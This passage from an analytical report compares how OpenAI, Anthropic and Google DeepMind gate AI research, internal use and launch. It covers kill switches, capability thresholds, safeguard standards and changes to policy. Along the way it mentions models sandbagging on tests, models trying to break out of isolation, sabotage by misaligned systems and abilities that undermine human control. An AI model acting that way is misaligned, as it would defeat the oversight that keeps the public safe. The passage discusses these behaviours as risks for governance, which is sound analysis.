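4. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the job gets no more output.

The last step finishes within 35 seconds of the order, because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. The job's program may keep running, but it can no longer use the model. If Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. The Insider reported that this default already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

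The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the August targets, that could take about an hour, though responders in September were much faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

The ability to stop a job is an operating control. The blocking criterion is a separate requirement, which OpenAI announced at the same time: every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. In September OpenAI had only recommended safety cases for reinforcement learning runs. By November it required them for a wider set of research work, including evaluations like the one in July. Raj does not report who approves a safety case, what it must show, or whether Control Room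 automatically refuses a job without one. One broad safety case might also cover many jobs, in which case individual researchers would have to do little more than fill in a form.

### The three stages

OpenAI's account of November 18 divides its safety measures among three stages, with safety reviews between them: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. During research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

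Once OpenAI employees use a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's code and internal messages. OpenAI can then no longer isolate the model as fully, so it relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

The review between research and internal deployment is the closest thing OpenAI has described to a release gate before internal use, and a model may not advance without it. OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but it has not published a standard for "sufficient". Outsiders may soon learn more, because OpenAI's first embedded assessors will focus on training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

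### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has fairly precise rules for telling the public that staff have been using a model, but contains little about approving that use before it starts.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than every model it has already analysed publicly. The rule counts only risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research. A model that was more dangerous only because of its greater knowledge of biological weapons would not trigger the rule while it was used only internally.

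The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff get the model, and the policy sets no deadline for the determination. If staff began using a model on March 1 and Anthropic made its determination on April 15, the analysis would be due on May 15, after almost eleven weeks of use. The rule does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime.

Risk Reports must also cover internal models that meet the same description on the coverage date. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company started using such a model between two reports, the next report has to explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This is useful because the people who approve internal use know they will have to defend it later. But the review happens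 after the model is already in use, so it may identify a mistake too late to prevent harm.

Anthropic may still require some approval before internal use. The RSO must approve "relevant" decisions about development as well as deployment, and the redacted section of the August *Risk Report* suggests that Anthropic reviews some models before its staff use them. But the policy does not specify which models need review or what result would keep a model out of use.

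Anthropic also paused work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The policy's rules on internal models concern analysis and publication, so they did not require these pauses. Like OpenAI's pauses, they are evidence that the company can stop work in progress, but they don't show what would oblige it to do so next time.

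Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. It lists this among its planned measures for models that can automate AI research. The goal is part of Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company treats as public targets rather than hard commitments, so missing it would not by itself stop training or internal use.

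### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework requires approval before high-risk internal uses of a model that has reached a capability level for AI research or misalignment. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's policy has an equally direct rule for internal use.

However, the rule does not cover a model that has reached only the level for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so an unrestricted version with strong cyber skills, like the one in OpenAI's July test, might not need approval. The term "high-risk" also leaves room for judgement about which uses count.

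Google DeepMind must complete its full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but it sets no equivalent deadline for internal use. An alert may identify a dangerous model earlier. A 2025 version of the framework, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes, named councils that might approve the response to an alert, including the company's AGI Safety Council. But an alert can go off only after someone tests the model, so if staff start using a new model before then, the company may not yet know that the use needed approval.

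## Whether the blocking criteria are fixed before the results are in

A developer can review a model at every stage and still have no gate if it decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can decide before testing how much help would be too much (the capability threshold), what test score would indicate that much help, and how well the safeguards must work before a model that can give that much help may ship.

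All three developers have published capability thresholds, but none of their policies gives the corresponding test scores or a numerical standard for how well safeguards against misuse must work.

### Capability thresholds

The table shortens the wording of OpenAI's 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google's framework. The Google DeepMind column also draws on the outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

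| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | TCL: lets actors with low to medium resources pose a material risk of an attack with "significant" harm |
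| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | CCL: the same ability, but with "severe" harm |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No threshold | CCL: helps with cyberattacks to a degree that creates a heightened risk of severe harm |
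| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | CCLs: substantially accelerates or automates AI development |

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic define the potential attacker in almost the same way, as someone with basic technical training and no special expertise. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. A fixed baseline year is a strength, because a comparison with whatever is already on the market could miss a series of small improvements.

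The words "meaningful" and "significantly" still leave plenty of room for interpretation. If 30% of novices in a trial completed a dangerous laboratory step with the model's help, and 20% did so without it, neither policy would settle whether that difference was large enough to meet its criterion.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is more concrete, at least since it revised the wording in May 2026. The new wording describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, a pool of perhaps a few hundred specialists whom the model would replace, and a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. That is specific enough for an expert to dispute. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, the TCL and the CCL for these weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". The outside review criticises the framework for not explaining how the two differ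 in practice.

The largest gap is in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's policy has no threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further study. It reasoned that stricter safeguards might be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns hacking, so no level of hacking ability would meet a threshold by itself, though Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents.

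### The numbers for automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both give figures for the point at which AI systems dramatically speed up AI research.

OpenAI puts a model at its Critical level for self-improvement if, for several months, the model causes "generational" improvements in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

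OpenAI rightly calls this a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before the condition was met, so a gate that relied on this figure alone would take effect late. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could put a model at the Critical level earlier but has no numerical threshold.

Anthropic's figure is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its worked example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. These gains multiply, so two years of progress is a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate means fitting those two years into one, which raises the yearly scale-up from 9 to 81 rather than 18.

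The 2025 version used the same method with a measured baseline. Anthropic estimated that from early 2018 to early 2024, computing power grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed another factor of 3. The product is about 35, and squaring that gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000 times in one year.

The current baseline is harder to check. To cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has observed without such help. Anthropic has to estimate the first rate, because nobody can observe it. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without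 AI tools. It admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's threshold is probably much lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's corresponds to five years of progress in one, which on Anthropic's example would be an effective scale-up of 9^5, or about 59,000 times. This comparison is rough because model generations and effective scale-ups are different units. Anthropic can also declare its threshold crossed when it expects a doubling, whereas OpenAI must observe the acceleration for months.

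### Test scores

A capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world, which developers can only estimate from tests. OpenAI has promised to set its indicative thresholds, the test scores it uses for this estimate, before testing. But its framework does not give the scores or identify who sets them, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI kept that promise or later changed the scores.

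Even a fixed score is only one input to the SAG's "holistic judgment". One sound reason for this is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), which would make a low score nearly meaningless. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. But the SAG can also discount a high score, and OpenAI does not specify how much evidence that would take.

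Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are looser still. Google may base them on test results, expert assessments or "other sources of information", so a threshold need not be a score. As a precaution, the company may change a threshold if models are improving so fast that the safety margin has become too small. It may also change one after an alert, if the model still seems far from the CCL.

A release gate should normally prevent a developer from moving a threshold after a model has reached it. Moving the alert threshold is easier to defend here, because the alert is only an early warning and the CCL does not change. But the finding that the model is still far from the CCL depends on experts' judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Without a published record of the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change,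 outsiders cannot tell whether Google corrected the threshold for a good reason or moved it for convenience.

### Anthropic's move from tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closer than this to fixed tests. Under it, Anthropic specified evaluations and had its board approve them in advance. Testers had to use 1% of the computing power to draw out the model's abilities and leave a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic repeated the full assessment at least every three months.

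In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy later set out this case in four parts.

1. Anthropic maps the likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause catastrophic harm, and argues that it has not missed an important one.
2. It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
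3. It shows that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with its safety training removed.
4. It forecasts informally how much further training and better techniques will raise the results before the next full assessment.

Anthropic said it made the change because tests written in advance could miss new risks, or could flag a model long before it was dangerous. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that getting the board's approval for each had become impractical, and that testing every three months had led teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It concluded that the science could not yet support a figure as precise as the sixfold buffer.

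The 2024 approach did less than the first to fix criteria in advance, because Anthropic chose the tests and judged the argument at the same time. But its default was stricter, since the policy required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model was safe enough.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Its current policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about a particular danger at each threshold, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

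Anthropic also no longer commits to meeting these recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It still reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards meet the recommended standard. But if the safeguards fall short, it does not have to hold the launch, except under some commitments that depend on competitors. The thresholds in version 3.4 are therefore mostly reporting criteria, and few of them are blocking criteria under this report's definition.

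### How good the safeguards must be

Before deploying a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no acceptable probability of such harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both count as sufficiently small, depending on who judged.

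OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard while selecting the safeguards, which suggests that it fixes the threshold before it has the results. However, its framework gives no values and warns that its examples of possible measures are not a checklist. The examples are specific enough to have numeric thresholds. They include how often expert attackers succeed with a given amount of resources, how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals), and how many accounts a tester can create without detection.

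The security rules are firmer. For High models, OpenAI requires practices such as multi-factor authentication, approval by several people before changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock staff for security incidents, and regular outside audits. An auditor could check most of these practices. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment", but does not define that phrase. For models that reach High in self-improvement, its guidelines list only the security controls.

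OpenAI's clearest blocking criterion is at the Critical level, where the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This blocks launch by default and applies even before there is a product. The framework does not define the Critical standard, however. OpenAI expected to define it before any model reached that level, but no revised framework had appeared when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. A company that writes the standard when it already has the model knows which safeguards it can manage, and could write the standard to fit them.

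Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic deliberately set no pass mark, explaining that the right one depends on other safeguards, such as how well it monitors use and how fast it responds to a jailbreak. The only figure in its security standard was the 5–10% of employees it expected to work on security or closely related matters.

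Version 3.4 sets useful comparative standards instead of a number. For a model that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as those it already has. These include filters for dangerous requests and answers that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Someone with access to the old and new filters could compare them by running the same attacks against both. For automated research, Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Neither standard measures how much risk remains.

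Google DeepMind has fixed more in advance about security than about misuse. For models that reach a misuse CCL, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND. According to the outside review, the additions include background checks for people with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-threat team, and attack exercises that imitate well-resourced adversaries. But Google may accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because similar models have equivalent protection. It may also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

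For deployment, Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a TCL or CCL to choose the specific safeguards, in light of the threats at that time. The safeguards must bring the risk to an "acceptable level" and should be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Flynn and colleagues presented the 2025 revision as sharpening the capability definitions and announced explicit decisions on whether a risk was acceptable. Making the decision explicit is an improvement, but the framework still does not supply a standard for making it.

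### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic then had to apply a set of stronger safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

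Anthropic followed this approach when it launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. This is good evidence of a cautious default in practice, because Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for stricter safeguards. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

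Version 3.4 has no general rule of this kind. The closest is the threshold for misaligned systems, which a model crosses once it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. For the other thresholds, Anthropic reports what it believes, and the policy does not commit it to assume the worst.

OpenAI has rated systems High as a precaution, though its written policy does not commit it to doing so. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could have asked for more evidence instead, and the framework does not specify which rating applies while the group waits.

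These precautions were relatively easy to take. Anthropic had already prepared its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI can still release a model rated High with filters, monitoring and access limits. OpenAI's written policy at the Critical level is to stop development, so treating a doubtful model as Critical would be far more disruptive. A developer's willingness to assume the worst at the lower level is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so at the higher one.

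For most risks, Google DeepMind has no rule on who must prove what after an alert. One exception is the TCL for stealth, which a model reaches if the company cannot rule out that the model's abilities significantly undermine human control. The outside review calls this wording "notably vague" and asks which tests would settle it. Google DeepMind may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, which are also hard to test for.

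### A published scoring of the frameworks

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading such policies from A to F, using seven criteria and 21 indicators. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

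Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median of the twelve companies was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the shortfall from 54% comes from practices that at least one competitor had already written down.

Some of the lowest scores were on the criteria closest to this section's question. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and acceptable risk, OpenAI scored 28%, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 21% each. For capability thresholds described in words, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored 25%, partly because it had only one level for most risks. The TCLs it added in 2026 partly address that criticism. On safeguards against misuse, OpenAI scored 75% for standards described in words, but no company scored above 10% for numerical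 standards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.

Google DeepMind did better on security. It received 50% for measurable security standards because it refers to RAND's levels, and only one other company scored above zero. OpenAI had the lowest score for describing what level of security would be enough, despite its detailed list of practices. Such a list is easier to audit than a claim about which attackers the practices will stop, but it doesn't specify which attackers those are.

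The scores measure what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it publishes, and that a threshold can earn points even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also acknowledge that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The focus on text also affects their ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but two broader assessments of the companies' safety work put Google DeepMind higher. The main limitation for judging a launch in late 2026 is the study's age, since it scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and predates version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's later removal of fixed safeguard requirements would probably lower its score on several of these criteria, but its Risk Reports might raise it on others.

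### The case for flexibility

The developers argue that they leave so much open because they don't yet know how to measure these dangers well. Anthropic's history gives this argument some support. In 2023 the company treated a certain level of ability in a model to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it judged that models at that level did not need them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. A threshold set too early can block a harmless model, or let through one that passes every planned test but is dangerous in a way nobody planned for.

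The objection to a single pass mark for safeguards is also fair, but it is a reason to set several numbers together rather than none, for example a maximum success rate for attackers and a maximum time to detect them. A filter that stops 99% of attacks may be good enough if the company catches the remaining attackers within minutes, and far too weak if it never looks for them.

Discretion also has a drawback, as a case at xAI, the developer of Grok, shows. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but outsiders can't tell, because it removed the thresholds after a model had exceeded them.

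I think the need for flexibility is a strong argument against fixing criteria for years, but a much weaker one against fixing them for a single launch. A developer that cannot predict the right tests for 2028 can still write down, the week before it tests a finished model, which tests it will run and which results would stop the release. The FAA's special conditions for novel aircraft features work in a similar way. The developer could still depart from its dated list with a signed waiver, and if publishing the list would help attackers, it could give it to its board or an outside assessor instead. Stelling and colleagues likewise accept that outside audits can provide accountability where a company does not make firm public commitments. OpenAI's indicative and efficacy thresholds come close to such a list, but none of the three policies requires the developer to file one with anyone before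 testing begins.

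## How the criteria can be relaxed or rewritten

A developer that fixes its criteria before testing can still change them before launch. If a model fails a criterion, the company can grant a waiver for that launch, which records the failure and leaves the criterion in force for the next model. It can also amend the criterion so that the model passes, and the amended version then applies to every later model until somebody reverses the change.

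Amending a criterion is the better choice if the company has learned that it was wrong. But the company can then truthfully say that the model met its policy, and only readers who compare the two versions will notice that the model failed the earlier one.

### Waivers

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy has a waiver procedure. The closest thing at OpenAI is the leadership's power to accept "any residual risks" when it makes the final decision, but the framework does not require it to name a criterion the model missed or to sign an exception.

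Anthropic instead relies on its rule for reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its last Risk Report. Like a waiver, the rule leaves the standard in place and records the exception. But it does not require anyone to approve the departure beforehand, and the public may learn of it months later.

Google DeepMind's criterion for a launch is that its governance function judges the residual risk acceptable. Any launch the function approves therefore meets the criterion, so there is little to waive. Much the same applies to OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

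Waivers matter more for firm rules, such as OpenAI's requirement of round-the-clock security staff for High models. If OpenAI could not fill the night shift in launch week, it would have to delay the launch, break the rule or rewrite it. A waiver procedure would let it legitimately launch with that one gap, and outsiders could later examine the decision. However, the six waivers of the Shuttle's O-ring constraint show that waivers achieve little if senior managers never see them.

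### When a competitor is less careful

All three developers consider what other companies' models can already do. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on one's own model prevent less harm. The relevant quantity is then marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

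Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI gives the same worry as its reason for the last condition, which would stop two companies that both followed it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not use the same rule to go lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker. But a third company with even weaker safeguards would let OpenAI lower its own again. The only remaining limit would then be the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

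The need for confirmation may be a bigger obstacle. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a November 30, 2026 essay in which OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

In every decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including their safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore count in favour of a particular launch without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI does not explain how this fits with the three conditions, which may apply only when the company lowers a general requirement.

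Anthropic's policy instead starts from the lower set of commitments, and an appendix lists three scenarios in which Anthropic would do more. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
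- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It then matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays if necessary.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay anything.

None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it says it fears. They also wouldn't require it to delay a model that could help with biological weapons but had not crossed the research threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may consider pausing in other circumstances, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither wording commits it to pause.

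OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what happens when they can't confirm what a rival is doing. OpenAI's stricter requirement remains, while Anthropic will probably stay with its weaker one, though it promises to use its best judgement.

Anthropic does make the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards with Anthropic's and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the report.

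This is a substantial hurdle, because either body could refuse. But the policy does not define when a partial role becomes a major one. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) makes judgement calls on interpretation and is one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. The RSO may therefore also decide whether anyone else has to approve.

Google DeepMind's ordinary assessment includes allowances for what other developers' models can do and how well those models are protected. A launch that benefits from these allowances therefore complies with the framework and is not an exception to it.

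### Who can change the policy

At Anthropic, the CEO and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides, as it does for launches. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

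Neither company has to give notice before changing its criteria. Anthropic could publish a weaker standard and launch a model under it the same day. A simple remedy would be a rule that amendments do not apply to a model already in final testing, but neither policy contains one.

Anthropic separates the power to change the rules from the power to approve a launch better than OpenAI does. Anthropic's CEO cannot approve a new version of its policy alone, while OpenAI's CEO, or the CEO's designee, approves both the rules and the launch. But Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has less say over the policy than over a report that relies on marginal risk. The board could remove the Trust's right to approve such reports after only consulting it, although the Trust has powers over the board that might discourage this. After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended an authority responsible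 for both technical requirements and waivers, which would have prevented Shuttle managers from getting around a refused waiver by changing the requirement.

Google DeepMind's framework does not show who approves a new version.

### The change eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched under the ASL-3 safeguards. It changed a footnote listing who ASL-3 security did not have to stop from stealing a model's weights. The old footnote listed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly very capable employees working for a state. The new one listed all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated insiders.

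Anthropic's change log gives separate reasons for two thresholds. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company worried that many people would use an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests, was more likely to cause this than theft, and judged that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, the danger was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which generally does not require theft.

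The second reason is convincing. The first has a weak point, because a single insider who stole the weights and published them would also give many people an unguarded model. The small number of possible thieves makes this less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic may have considered this and found it too remote, but it does not discuss it in the change log.

It does not explain the timing either. Anthropic's list of updates calls the change "a minor revision". The analysis may have been sound, and the company may also have been unable to meet the old wording by the launch date. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 would have passed under the earlier footnote. If Anthropic had used a waiver instead, it would have had to say that the model did not meet the original standard, and that standard would still have applied to the next model.

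Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the launch, but when it made the change, it already knew which model would need it.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change the following February. Version 2.2 had still described the policy as Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment had always had an exception, though many readers understood it as an unconditional promise to pause.

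*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

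Version 3.0 dropped the language about pausing. It also moved several demanding safeguards to the list of recommendations for the whole industry. One of these safeguards is RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers.

Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

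When it announced the new version, Anthropic also described practical problems with the old one. Its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Without clear evidence, Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act when models reached its thresholds, and it thought the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness. Some future requirements might also be impossible for one company to meet. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

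Another of Anthropic's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold if crossing it requires the company to adopt costly safeguards or pause.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They argue that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies the launch will not, in their view, have the same effect. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding the new reports. They note that some people have lost trust in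 Anthropic, which had let the public believe that the old commitment was firmer than it was.

They eventually took a more favourable view. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own requirements: pause and fall behind, use the exception and argue that its marginal risk was small, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping a commitment it won't follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They value its safety roadmap and Risk Reports, although Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

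They object to using the exception because it rewards a company for underestimating its marginal risk. But the current policy keeps that incentive, since Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic now has to admit openly that the total risk is high, and in the most important cases it needs approval from the board and the LTBT. These are improvements, but Anthropic could have added them to the old policy.

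Anthropic could therefore also have kept the pause as the default and launched anyway only with a published waiver, approved by the board and the Trust. The collective action argument would still have applied, because Anthropic could have used the waiver whenever pausing would have done more harm than good, but the launch team would have had to make the case for each exception. If Anthropic had needed a waiver for every model, the default might have become a formality, as the O-ring constraint did. Even so, the public would have learned from each waiver which safeguard was missing. Williams and Freund suggest something similar but milder, that the board should sign off before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability level.

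The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in summer and autumn 2026 offer some evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing. In its November essay, OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", in The Free Press Journal's words. Both companies nevertheless paused without knowing whether their competitors would do the same, which suggests that a frontier developer can withstand pausing alone for a few weeks. The evidence is much weaker for the longer pauses that Anthropic's argument is mainly about, such as one that lasts until a company can keep out a state's best hackers.

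### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI stated this as an expectation, so it did not break a promise when events turned out differently.

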